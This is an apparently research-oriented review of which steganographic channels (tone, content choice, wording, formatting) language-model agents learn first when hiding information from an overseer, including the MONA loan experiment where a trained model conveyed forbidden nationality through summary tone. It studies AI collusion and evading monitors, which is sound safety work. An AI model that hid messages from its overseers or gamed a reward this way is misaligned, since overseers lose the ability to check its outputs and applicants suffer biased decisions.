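# Which ways of hiding information in text language-model agents learn first under reinforcement learning and in-context feedback

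## Senders, receivers, overseers and the channels that text offers

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an observer does not suspect the message exists. Encryption, by contrast, makes a message unreadable but does not hide the fact of communication. Steganography that uses written language as the carrier is called linguistic steganography. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods. In the standard account, two parties agree beforehand on a secret key, a procedure for embedding the message and a procedure for extracting it.

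A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and developers now set several such models to work together as agents, which exchange messages and act on them. Two agents may do better at their shared task if one passes on information that it has orders to withhold. Nobody gives them a key for hiding it, but if success brings a reward, they may find some feature of ordinary text that can carry the information, such as a warmer tone or a pattern of bold type. Which features they find first, and why, is an open question.

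Suppose a bank uses a model to summarise loan applications, and a second step reads only the summary and predicts whether the bank will grant the loan. In the records used to compute the reward, the applicant's nationality determined the outcome, so a summary that conveyed nationality would make the prediction much more accurate. The bank forbids this and penalises any summary that mentions nationality. The model can still convey it by describing applicants of one nationality warmly and those of the other coldly. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, trained a model on a task of this kind until the tone of its summaries revealed the decision.

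In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through letters that a warden reads. The prisoner who writes is the sender, the one who acts on the letter is the receiver, and the warden is the overseer, who may be a person or another model. The payload is the hidden information, which in the loan example is the applicant's nationality or the decision that follows from it. The cover text is the ordinary message that carries the payload, here the summary. A channel is any feature of the text whose variation can carry hidden information. A single model can be both sender and receiver, as when it writes a summary and then decides from that summary alone.

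Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, distinguish two skills, hidden messaging and hidden computation. In hidden messaging, the sender already knows the payload and only has to place it in the cover text. In hidden computation, a model uses the cover text as scratch paper. For example, it might track a coin through a long series of flips while appearing to answer an unrelated question, recording each intermediate result in the text and reading it back to compute the next. Schulz and colleagues also study an intermediate case, encoded reasoning, in which the model computes in an illegible notation but doesn't try to make the text look innocent. The loan example and the central question about channels both concern hidden messaging. Experiments on hidden computation are also relevant because they use many of the same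 channels, but a model may fail at them because it has to compute and conceal at once, not because the channel is unsuitable.

### Channels from coarse to fine

A channel is coarse when one hidden value is spread across a whole message, and fine when each value is carried by a single word, letter or mark. The following list runs roughly from coarse to fine. The capacities are upper limits in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

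| Channel | Illustration | Rough capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and emphasis | The same income sounds reassuring or worrying | 1 bit per message for two tones |
| Choice of content | The summary includes or omits an optional fact | 1 bit per optional fact |
| Word choice | "Job" or "employment" | 1 bit per place where two words fit equally well |
| Word order and initials | The order of a five-item list; the first letters of words | About 6.9 bits for the list; at most 4.7 bits per initial |
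| Formatting | A word in plain type, bold, italic or some other style | About 2.3 bits per word for five styles |
| Arbitrary choices within a task | Which items go into a trial packing of a bag | 1 bit per yes-or-no choice |

A coarse semantic cue is a difference in overall meaning or attitude that most readers interpret alike. Tone is the clearest example, but choice of content can also serve as one. Anwar and colleagues built one test code in which summaries for one group of applicants stayed neutral, while summaries for the other included complaints about missing credit history and collateral, which the form had never asked for. In another, the summaries presented the same schooling and occupation as a strength for one group and a weakness for the other. They class such codes as semantic because the hidden signal lies in what the text asserts.

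Further down the list, a fine-grained lexical code varies the wording of a text without changing its apparent meaning. It is a convention that gives hidden meaning to particular words, letters or word orders. The classic example is substituting synonyms, and Yan and colleagues also describe methods that reorder the parts of a sentence or switch it between active and passive voice. A formatting code keeps the wording the same and hides information in layout or typography, such as capital letters in headings, the choice between numbered lists and dashes, extra spaces, or characters that look identical on the screen but differ in the underlying file.

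The last row of the table doesn't fit well into any scheme based on language. Schulz and colleagues use the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. One approach is to try many random packings and keep the best. Any given trial can include or omit the first item, so the sender can base that choice on the payload. The text reports real content, and an overseer who checks every sum will find no errors.

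The arithmetic behind the capacities is short. If a feature can take *n* values that the receiver can tell apart, it carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, and the capacities of independent features add up. A two-way tone therefore carries at most log₂(2) = 1 bit per message, however long the message is. Suppose instead that each of ten words bears one of five typographical marks. Each word carries log₂(5), about 2.32 bits, and the ten together carry

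10 × log₂(5) ≈ 23.2 bits.

If each of ten words carries one of five marks, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible arrangements, a little more than 2²³, so the marks can carry about 23 bits. A five-item list has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so its order can carry log₂(120) ≈ 6.9 bits. One version of the knapsack task asked for 24 trial packings of five items, which gives 120 yes-or-no choices and so up to 120 bits. The code in the experiment used only the first item of each packing, for a total of 24 bits.

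Real messages carry less information than these ceilings for several reasons. Sentences have to make sense, which rules out most sequences of initials. Repeating a convention throughout a text adds no information. A summary that uses "employment" eight times and never "job" still conveys one bit, though the repetition makes that bit harder to miss or destroy. Misreading also reduces capacity. If a receiver mistakes a warm tone for a cold one, or the reverse, in 10% of messages, the capacity of the two-way tone falls from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits under standard information theory.

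The capacity agents need depends on what they have to convey. Distinguishing two nationalities, or accept from reject, takes one bit, which is exactly what tone can carry. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which there are four equally likely secrets and the sender picks one of four accurate summaries of the same public report. The choice of summary can carry log₂(4) = 2 bits, just enough to identify the secret. If the sender had only two distinguishable tones, the receiver would have one best guess for each and would be right at most half the time. Agents may therefore settle on a coarse cue in a one-bit experiment partly because the task gives them no reason to look for a finer one. Any claim that coarse cues come first in general should take this into account.

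Steganography engineers have found far more capacity in text than the table suggests. Yan and colleagues explain that older methods edited a finished text, which has a limited number of places where a synonym fits, whereas a language model can use the payload to guide its choice of every token. A choice among eight equally likely continuations carries three bits, and the next token may carry three more. The newer methods normally assume that sender and receiver share a key, a prompt and access to the same model. Agents that must find their own code start without that agreement, and capacity is useless to them until the receiver can decode the messages. The measure of success for such a pair is its compatibility, the expected accuracy with which the receiver recovers the payload from that sender's messages.

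### Changing the weights and changing the context

Agents can improve at passing a payload in two quite different ways. In gradient-based reinforcement learning, the developer changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how probable each next token is. The model writes a batch of outputs, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the outputs with high scores more likely in future. In its simplest form the change in the weights that follows from one output is proportional to

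(reward − average reward) × gradient of log(probability of that output).

The first factor is positive when an output beats the average and negative when it falls below it. The second points in the direction that makes that output more probable. Over many updates, a slight accidental link between payload and wording can grow into a consistent pattern if it raises the reward.

An overseer can influence this loop through the reward. In Schulz and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the model was rewarded for values that a decoder could recover from its text, and this reward shrank in proportion to how suspicious a monitoring model rated the answer.

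The formula also shows that an update acts only on outputs the model has produced, so a useful code that never appears in the samples is never rewarded. Schulz and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has to discover a behaviour before it can reinforce it. They therefore add a comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which also changes weights but trains the model to reproduce finished examples that already contain the code. This tests whether a model can acquire a code at all, but not whether it would have discovered the code itself.

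In-context optimization adds feedback to the context, the text the model reads before writing its next answer, without changing the model's weights. Dineen and colleagues give each agent its own record. After every round, the sender's record gains the secret, the message it sent and whether the pair succeeded, while the receiver's gains the message, its own guess and the same result. Both agents see their updated records in the next round.

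A change in the weights persists in later conversations without a reminder in the prompt, and it can build an association that the model did not have before. An agent loses what it learned in context when the record is gone, and it can learn this way only through abilities that its fixed weights already provide, above all the ability to notice a pattern in earlier rounds and continue it. But context can change behaviour after a single round, whereas gradient methods usually take many small steps.

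Experimenters also use the context to describe a ready-made code to the model and show it a few worked examples. Schulz and colleagues do this in most of their in-context tests. A model that follows such a code has learned it from instruction, so its success is weak evidence of what it would find through feedback alone. According to Dineen and colleagues, Mathew and others (2025) reported collusion both through gradient updates and through separate in-context learners that rewrote the agents' instructions. This report does not weigh the experiments by Mathew and others as evidence.

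### Three senses of "found first"

The claim that agents find one channel before another can mean three things, and each calls for its own kind of experiment.

"First" may mean earliest in training. To measure this, the experimenter leaves several channels open in a single run and inspects the model's messages regularly during training. If, in a hypothetical run, tone starts to track the payload at step 100 and a private pattern of words does so only at step 1,000, the model learned to use tone first. Messages from the finished model alone cannot show whether it used an earlier code and then dropped it.

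A channel may also count as learned first if it needs the fewest examples. To measure this, the experimenter assigns one code per run and records how much training, or how many worked examples, each run takes to reach a set standard. For supervised fine-tuning, Schulz and colleagues count the steps until a model places 95% of the hidden values correctly. Such figures are useful for comparing the difficulty of codes under equal conditions, but they don't show whether a model would discover a code by itself, because the experimenter supplies it.

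In the remaining sense, the first channel is the one agents choose most often when they are free to choose. To measure this, an experimenter gives many separate pairs of agents, or many separate runs, a payload but no code, and counts which channels they settle on. Schulz and colleagues include a version in which the model designs its own scheme before applying it. This falls somewhat short of spontaneous discovery, because the model learns from the instruction to design a scheme that the aim is to hide information.

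The three measures can disagree. A formatting code, such as putting every third word in bold, might take very little training once somebody has described it, yet never appear in a run where the model must invent it, because ordinary answers don't contain that pattern. A tone might appear early and then be replaced by a channel with more capacity. Popularity is also biased by familiarity, since agents may keep choosing a channel they know when another would have taken no longer to learn. A result on one measure therefore supports a claim about another only with a further argument about how models explore.

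### Public codes, private codes and the steganographic gap

Codes differ in who can read them as well as in where they sit in the text. A capable reader can use a public code without special training or any history with the sender. For example, any competent model or person can guess from the warm or cold tone of a loan summary which applicant the writer favours. A private code works only for a reader with the right training or history. If two agents have come to use one harmless phrase for "accept" and another for "reject", an outsider can't infer the decision from those phrases.

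Coarse codes are often public and fine codes private, but there are exceptions. An acrostic, which spells out a word in the first letters of successive lines, is a fine code, but it is public because anyone who thinks to look can read it. Tone is coarse, but it could become private if two agents reversed its usual meaning, so that praise meant rejection.

The classical way to measure how private a code is compares the suspect text with innocent text. If hidden messages follow exactly the same statistical distribution as ordinary ones, no observer can do better than guess. Anwar and colleagues object that nobody has a trustworthy sample of innocent text for a language model whose normal style shifts with its training, and they propose looking at what readers can do with the message instead.

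Their measure, the steganographic gap, starts from a question with a known answer, such as what the loan decision was. The receiver answers it once without the message and once with it, and the improvement in its score is the receiver's gain. A comparison reader of similar ability, who does not know the code, goes through the same procedure. Then

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − comparison reader's gain,

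and the normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

normalised gap = 1 − (comparison reader's gain ÷ receiver's gain).

The formal definition bases both gains on the best performance each kind of reader could achieve. In practice, experimenters estimate the gains by prompting actual models, which may perform below their best. When both gains are positive and the receiver's is larger, the normalised gap is the fraction of the useful information that the receiver can extract but the comparison reader cannot.

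In one experiment by Anwar and colleagues, the task was to say which side up a coin ended after a series of flips. Reinforcement learning had taught one model to reason about the coin with two substitute words for heads and two for tails, and this model served as both sender and receiver. Its written reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of the comparison reader, which had learned only one substitute for each side, by 37 points. The gap is therefore 15 points, and the normalised gap is 15 ÷ 52, or about 0.29, meaning that the comparison reader missed a little under a third of the receiver's gain. The normalised gap rose to 0.92 with a reader that had learned none of the substitutes, and was close to zero with an identical copy of the receiver.

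The same model wrote the text in all three comparisons, which shows that the gap depends on the two readers as well as the message. A weak comparison reader can make plain prose look like a private code, because the measure cannot distinguish deliberate concealment from a difference in skill. The gap is negative when the comparison reader benefits more from the message than the receiver does. It also varies with the question. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words of some reasoning traces but left the numbers legible. They found almost no gap when the reader wanted the numerical answer and a large one when the reader was looking for a particular remark in the text.

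A sender can also break the overseer's rule when the gap is zero. If the tone of a loan summary reveals a decision based on nationality, every capable reader gains as much from it as the receiver does, so the measure detects no private code. An overseer that only searches for forbidden words may still let the summary through.

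## Why a shared code is hard to start and how common meaning helps

A code raises the reward only when both the sender and the receiver use it, so neither agent can start one alone. Suppose the sender in the loan example begins to write "employment" for applicants the bank will accept and "job" for the others. If the receiver attaches no meaning to the choice, its predictions and the reward don't change, so the sender has no reason to continue. A receiver that begins to treat the two words differently also gains nothing unless the sender already uses them systematically.

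### Signalling games

Game theorists study this problem with the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. Skyrms (2008) sets out the standard version in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Chance picks one of several states, and only the sender sees which. The sender chooses a signal, and the receiver sees it and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players earn 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise. Lewis called a code that always succeeds a "signalling system". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows the two signalling systems in the two-state game. Signal 0 can stand for state 0 and signal 1 for state 1, or the other way round. With four states and four signals, there are 24 signalling systems. The players have no conflict of interest, but the rules give them no reason to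 choose one code over another.

A signalling system is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Ignoring each other is also an equilibrium, which Skyrms calls a pooling equilibrium. If the sender sends the same signal in every state, the receiver can do no better than choose the act that suits the most probable state. If the receiver always chooses that act, the sender gains nothing by varying its signals. With three or more states, there are also partial pooling equilibria, in which the sender uses one signal for two of the states and the receiver is right in only one of them.

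*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge choose their policies, whereas Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. In Skyrms's main model, a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Policy-gradient training similarly compares each reward with an average, and Skyrms notes that the model is also a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. If one state is much more probable than the other, or if there are three states, a sizeable share of starting points can lead to pooling or partial pooling instead. Occasional random changes of strategy help some but not all populations escape these outcomes.

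*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) analyses a simpler learner that works like a set of urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with balls for the possible signals, and the receiver has one for each signal, with balls for the possible acts. Each player draws a ball, does what it indicates, and after a success adds another ball of the same kind. Say every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and the first success comes in state 1 with signal A. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two balls for A and one for B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The pair will now succeed about 61% of the time in state 1 but only 42% in state 2, because the receiver is more likely to choose act 1 when the sender uses A in state 2. Expected accuracy has risen from 50% to only 51.4%.

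Argiento and colleagues proved in 2009 that this process eventually produces a perfect code in the two-state game. For larger games, Hu and colleagues proved that the expected payoff rises on average, but that the players may settle on a flawed code in which one state has two signals and several other states share one. One such code in the paper earns 80% of the best possible payoff.

### What the messages carry and what the receiver gets

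When two agents fail to communicate, the fault may lie with either of them. Dineen and colleagues separate the two cases with a pair of quantities. Their compatibility, *J*, is the pair's expected accuracy on a fresh payload. For *K* equally likely payloads,

*J* = (1/*K*) × Σₛ Σₘ *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*) × *q*ᴿ(*s* | *m*),

where *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*) is the probability that the sender writes message *m* when the payload is *s*, and *q*ᴿ(*s* | *m*) is the probability that the receiver guesses *s* on reading *m*. The sums run over all payloads and all messages. Both probabilities depend on what the agents have experienced so far, and the calculation holds that experience fixed.

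The other quantity, *V*, is the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows exactly how often the sender uses each message for each payload:

*V* = (1/*K*) × Σₘ maxₛ *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*).

For each message, this receiver guesses the payload that most often leads the sender to write it. An actual receiver assigns each payload a probability, and these add up to 1. For any message, it therefore obtains a weighted average of the sender's probabilities of writing it, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so *J* never exceeds *V*.

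With four payloads, a sender that writes a different fixed message for each has a *V* of 1, but *J* is 0.25 if the receiver guesses at random. If the sender instead picks its messages at random, *V* falls to 0.25, because even an ideal receiver would do no better than chance. *J* is 0.25 in both cases, but in the first, only the receiver still has to learn. High *V* with low *J* therefore means that the text contains the payload but the receiver cannot yet read it.

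Dineen and colleagues found signs of this state in their own games. They built a dictionary from the messages and true payloads at the end of each game, matching each sentence to the payload it most often accompanied, and used it to decode messages from round four. The dictionary was right more often than the receiver had been in that round, by 9.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.3 to 17.7). No fixed dictionary can beat *V* on average, so its expected advantage over the receiver is a lower bound on the gap between *V* and *J*. Most of the difference came from nine games that later reached perfect accuracy, which suggests that those senders became consistent before their receivers caught up. However, the interval is wide, and the dictionary relies on later messages and true payloads that the receivers never saw.

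### A two-message illustration

A small example, which does not model any particular experiment, makes the starting problem exact. There are two equally likely payloads and two messages. For each payload, call one of the messages its match. The sender writes the matching message with probability 1/2 + *a*, and the receiver reads a message as its match with probability 1/2 + *b*. At *a* = 0 the sender chooses at random, and at *a* = 0.5 it follows the code perfectly. The same goes for *b* and the receiver. The receiver is right if both agents follow the code or if both depart from it, so

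*J* = (1/2 + *a*)(1/2 + *b*) + (1/2 − *a*)(1/2 − *b*) = 1/2 + 2*ab*.

An ideal receiver would reach *V* = 1/2 + *a*, as long as *a* is not negative.

The slope of *J* with respect to *a* is 2*b*, so how much the sender gains from a small move towards the code depends entirely on the receiver. When *b* = 0, the sender can adopt the code or drop it without changing the reward. The receiver's slope is 2*a*, so the receiver has no gradient to learn from while the sender leans neither way (*a* = 0).

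Now let both agents improve continuously, each at a rate equal to its own slope, which mathematicians call gradient flow. If both leans start at a small value ε, they grow exponentially, and the pair reaches full accuracy after a time of

*t* = (1/2) × ln(0.5/ε).

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter. A start at ε = 0.2 takes about 0.46 units, and a start at ε = 0.001 takes about 3.1, nearly seven times as long.

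That comparison makes the weak start look better than it is, because it assumes that the sender knows its slope exactly. A real learner has to estimate the slope from rewards of 0 and 1. Given a payload, the matching message succeeds with probability 1/2 + *b* and the other with probability 1/2 − *b*, a difference of 2*b*. If the sender tries each message *n* times, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(1/(2*n*)) when *b* is small. The true difference equals one standard error when *n* is about 1/(8*b*²).

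| Starting lean of both agents | Accuracy at the start | Time to full accuracy | Trials per message for the difference to equal one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 0.46 | about 3 |
| 0.01 | 50.02% | 1.96 | about 1,250 |
| 0.001 | 50.0002% | 3.11 | about 125,000 |

Even one standard error is weak evidence, and two would take four times as many trials. So the main difficulty with a weak start is the number of samples needed to notice that one message works better, which grows with the inverse square of the lean.

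Only one agent needs to lean toward a code at the start. If the receiver begins at *b* = 0.2 and the sender at *a* = 0, the sender has a slope of 0.4 from the outset, and the pair reaches full accuracy in about 0.83 units of time. When the leans differ, the sign of *a* + *b* determines which of the two codes the pair learns. Language models adjust scores that are then converted into probabilities, which slows the final approach to full accuracy but does not help a sender whose receiver is at *b* = 0.

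### Where the first lean comes from

Agents that start without a language depend on chance. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) describes games in which the agents' language starts without meaning and acquires it only through many attempts at the task. In such studies, one network typically describes an image and another has to pick it out from several. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) reports that Lazaridou and others (2017) showed that stable protocols can emerge when such agents train together under a shared reward, but that the results often transfer poorly to other agents.

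*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) reviews work by Eccles and others (2019), who added a training bias to encourage "positive listening", meaning that the receiver's behaviour depends on the message it gets. In the illustration, this bias pushes *b* away from zero before the sender has given the receiver any reason to listen. A version that considered only one time step brought no improvement.

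A shared code is even harder to start when an adversary can read the messages. Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, trained a speaker and a listener to refer to things without informing an adversary. The pair developed covert signals when it had extra training time or shared knowledge about the adversary. The resulting languages had fewer and more ambiguous messages. These agents had no human language to draw on, so the result bears only indirectly on language models, but it fits the idea that a private code is harder to establish than a public one.

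A sender may also favor different signals in different states for reasons unrelated to the receiver. Skyrms describes a game where each signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3 in one state and by nothing in the other, while listening lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. Pooling is no longer an equilibrium in this game. The sender does better by matching signals to states even if the receiver ignores them, and once it does, the receiver gains more from listening than it loses. A language model that writes more warmly about applicants it is going to accept, merely because people tend to write that way, would likewise give the receiver a reason to listen.

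Two language models have a further advantage because both have learned from large amounts of human text. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can coordinate without speaking if one option, which he called a focal point, stands out to all of them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match once in a hundred attempts, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

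Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models coordination questions from two sets of 14 that earlier researchers had tried on about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score depended on how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer. When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When told to coordinate, they remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models relied on the order of the options and on structural regularities, and in the Nottingham set they favoured options in the centre, while people also drew on cultural associations. Asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their scores to human level or above. More reasoning did not help, and one model often deliberated at length only to choose the first item on a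 randomly shuffled list.

On this evidence, order and position may stand out to a pair of models as much as anything in the meaning of a text. But agreeing on an answer is easier than agreeing on a code. Two agents that always name the first option coordinate perfectly but pass no information. To send hidden messages, they must share a whole mapping from payloads to messages.

In Shirnin and Kudelya's game, one instance of a model describes two words, and a separate instance, with no memory of earlier rounds, uses the descriptions to guess which word is the target. Both know the rules but have no agreed signal. Most of the seven models did much worse when the sender had to avoid signals that a casual reader would notice. In a smaller test, pairs from different model families identified the target in 40% to 83% of cases, against 25% by chance. Same-model pairs scored 100%, but only because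 the experimenters had selected 30 word pairs on which each model already succeeded with itself, so the size of the difference means little. Aharon and colleagues found that models from a single family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, which is better evidence that related models share more expectations.

An odd association shared by two copies of a model can start a code just as well as a meaning everybody knows. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* that the protocols vision-language models develop are often easier for the models to understand than for people. A code that starts from ordinary meaning also may not keep that meaning. *Detecting Covert Collusion* notes in its review of earlier work that agents that adapt to each other can drift away from shared language.

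### Writing a code and reading it

Even when both agents know the same code, they may not be equally good at using it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) scored encoding and decoding separately. They gave three models an ordinary writing task, a short payload and one of six encoding rules, and collected 7,200 texts. A program then checked whether the payload could be recovered from each text, and the model that wrote the text tried to decode it with the same rule. Because the experimenters supplied the rule, the results measure skill in using a code and don't show how agents would learn one.

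The models failed to recover the payload from 2,379 texts. The program could reconstruct it from 168 of those (7%), so the receiver had failed to decode a payload that the sender had encoded successfully. The program found no usable encoding in the rest, although it checked for only a limited set of patterns. When a model knows the rule and reads its own texts, most failures therefore seem to happen during encoding.

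Whether a hidden payload is recovered can depend heavily on which model reads the text. Tailor and colleagues tested three models on 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that encoded the payload in a pattern of word lengths. Gemini recovered 157 of the payloads, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. All three received the same texts and the same general rule, which did not mention word lengths, but Gemini was mostly reading text written by the same model. All three decoded nearly all payloads that appeared openly as encoded strings, so the hard part was finding the symbols in ordinary prose.

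A further test on 72 texts supports this. GPT-5.4 mini rebuilt 29 of the payloads from symbols it had extracted itself, and all 72 when the experimenters supplied the correct symbols. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 25 to 56, so it also made errors when rebuilding payloads from correct symbols. In the two-message illustration, a receiver that often misreads the symbols has a small *b* even if it knows the rule perfectly, so the sender gets little reward for using the code. With tone, the receiver doesn't have to extract symbols, because it makes one judgement about the whole message.

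A receiver may also recover a payload by guessing it rather than decoding the text. When the experimenters changed a single character of the hidden payload in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original version 44 times and the altered one only four times, apparently because it completed a phrase that looked familiar. *J* and *V* avoid this problem by assuming that all payloads are equally likely, so a receiver cannot score well by guessing what a message probably says.

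Learning also depends on which model sends and which receives. In one of Dineen and colleagues' experiments, a receiver running GPT-5.6 Sol identified the payload from Claude Sonnet 5's messages 64.7% of the time after 24 rounds. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected by chance, and Sonnet gave the same guess on every final check. If a receiver always makes the same guess, the sender can't learn which messages work better.

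### Which channels should come first

If several channels are available and otherwise equal, agents should first learn the ones that sender and receiver already interpret the same way. The agents' initial biases are largest in those channels, so these channels give the strongest reward signal and take the fewest trials to learn. Tone is an obvious candidate because its meaning is widely shared, and the loan experiments of Anwar and colleagues fit this prediction.

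The prediction is about whether the sender and receiver interpret a cue the same way, and coarseness is only a rough guide to that. A list in its natural order is a fairly fine channel, but two models may well agree on what the first and last places mean. Coarse cues have a separate advantage because feedback on one message applies to many others. Dineen and colleagues calculate how quickly a receiver would learn if it treated every message separately, crossing off a guess after each failure and keeping it after a success. With a fixed sender, four payloads and four messages, its expected accuracy reaches about 50% after four rounds and 99% after 24. With a trillion equally likely messages, its accuracy is still 25% after 24 rounds because it almost never sees the same message twice. A receiver that responds to warmth can apply what it learned from one favourable sentence to any other. A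 sender can get a similar benefit with a fine code by reusing the same few phrases.

Several conditions could change the expected order, including low channel capacity. If the receiver can distinguish only *M* messages, *V* cannot exceed *M*/*K*, so two tones allow at most 12.5% accuracy with 16 payloads. That is still twice the chance rate, and agents might learn to use tone early because of that gain. But a channel with more distinguishable messages allows higher accuracy, and the agents may prefer it if both can partly read it from the start. They could also get stuck using tone, as players do in a partial pooling equilibrium.

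A penalty on the obvious cue has a more direct effect. In the two-message illustration, suppose that one of the messages carries a penalty *c*. When that message is the matching one, the sender gains 2*b* − *c* by using it, so it will use it only if *b* is greater than *c*/2. With a penalty of 0.5, the sender avoids the message if the receiver starts at *b* = 0.2. If the receiver already read the code perfectly, the sender would still gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and would keep using the message. Penalties can therefore prevent a code from forming even when they are too small to break an existing one. If an overseer penalises only what it recognises, the most widely understood channel receives the largest penalty, which may make a private alternative easier to establish.

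Experimenters can also remove the starting problem by supplying a code. In supervised fine-tuning, the sender's training signal does not depend on a receiver. If a fixed decoder computes the reward, *b* is at its maximum from the first step, which removes the disadvantage a formatting code would have with a receiver that did not understand it. How fast a model learns in such an experiment depends on how readily it can produce the code.

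Finally, strong expectations can favour the wrong code. If the sender leans towards one code by 0.2 and the receiver leans equally far towards the opposite one, accuracy starts at 42%. Under exact gradient flow, both leans shrink to zero and accuracy rises only to 50%, until chance tips the pair towards one code. Learning is harder still when an agent is nearly certain of the wrong reading. A receiver that gives the right reading a probability of only 1% will rarely try it, and under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, its learning signal is about 25 times weaker than that of a receiver with no preference. In Dineen and colleagues' games with weather sentences, receivers were wrong every time at first when the mapping contradicted the familiar order from clear skies to storms, although with four sentences, feedback soon corrected them.

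## Tone before private codes: the loan-application experiments

The loan example comes from a real experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), and that experiment offers the most direct evidence so far on which channel a model finds first in training. The researchers were working at Google DeepMind on a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and they needed tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning would teach a model to cheat over two steps. In one of these tasks, the model could cheat by passing an applicant's nationality through a loan summary.

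### A decision made from a summary

A program generated the applications, each of which gave the applicant's age, gender, nationality, occupation, education, income and expenses, and asked for $5,000. Expenses differed from income by a random amount, so about half of the applicants earned more than they spent. The program marked these applicants "accept" and the rest "reject", then reversed 30% of the labels at random. Finally, it made everyone marked "accept" Welsh and everyone marked "reject" English. Whether applicants earned more than they spent therefore predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

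Gemini 1.5 Flash handled each application in two steps. It first summarized the factors that mattered for the decision, and was told not to state a decision. It then saw only that summary and answered "accept" or "reject". An answer that matched the label earned 1 point and any other answer lost 1. The overseer, a second copy of the model with fixed weights, rated how far each summary discussed or hinted at nationality. The first copy lost up to 1 point for a high rating.

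These rules set a ceiling for honest behaviour. A model that decides by cash flow alone is right 70% of the time, so its average score for decisions is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

No other detail in the application helps predict the label. Over many applications, a model can score above 0.4 only if the summary contains information about nationality.

### What ordinary training produced

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for the decision also counts towards the reward for the summary before it. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model this way in five runs, with different data order and random sampling in each. The trained model scored well above the honest ceiling, while the overseer's average penalty stayed below 0.002 points.

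To check that nationality was responsible, the researchers swapped the nationality in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the correct label. A model that ignored nationality would still score 0.4 on the altered applications, while one that relied only on nationality would get every decision wrong and score −1. The trained model's score fell sharply, so nationality was influencing its decisions.

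For example, two summaries described the same teacher, who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113, which leaves $355. Neither summary mentioned her nationality. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary described her as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but when it listed her as English, the summary described her as having "very little disposable income" and recommended further checks on her employment history.

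The model also made applicants look worse by pointing out what their applications lacked. A veterinary technician had $4,589 left over each year, but the summary described the expenses as "substantial" and presented the lack of a credit history and a stated loan purpose as weaknesses. No application in the data contained either item, so the model could mention or omit their absence for any applicant. The channel therefore mixes tone with choice of content. Both are coarse semantic cues, and a reader can get the message without separating them.

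The summaries still had four or five bullet points late in training, as they had before it, and the main difference Farquhar and colleagues saw was stronger sentiment. They identified tone by reading the summaries. The swap test shows that nationality affected the decisions but cannot show which feature of the text conveyed nationality. Rewriting the summaries in a neutral tone, while changing as little else as possible, would have tested the role of tone more directly.

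### Why tone had a head start

Section 2's two-message illustration suggests why tone was easy to learn here. The receiver already leaned towards the right reading, because an untrained model is more likely to reject an applicant whose summary sounds worrying. The sender probably leaned the right way too. Cash flow is positive for 70% of Welsh applicants and 30% of English applicants, so a summary whose tone follows the finances already matches the label 70% of the time. In the illustration's notation, this is a lean of *a* = 0.2 before the sender has learned anything about nationality. Training then only had to make the tone depend on nationality as well as on finances.

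In one experiment from the same project, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the overseer's score, so the model earned a bonus for discussing nationality. It could have collected the bonus and made the loan decision easy by writing "Welsh" or "English", but it still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The researchers think Gemini tended not to mention nationality even before training, so reinforcement learning had few samples of it to reinforce.

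In this one unplanned run, the model didn't learn to state nationality plainly, even when doing so earned a higher reward. A plain statement is also easier to read than any tone, so the penalty can't be the main reason the model chose tone.

### Removing the incentive

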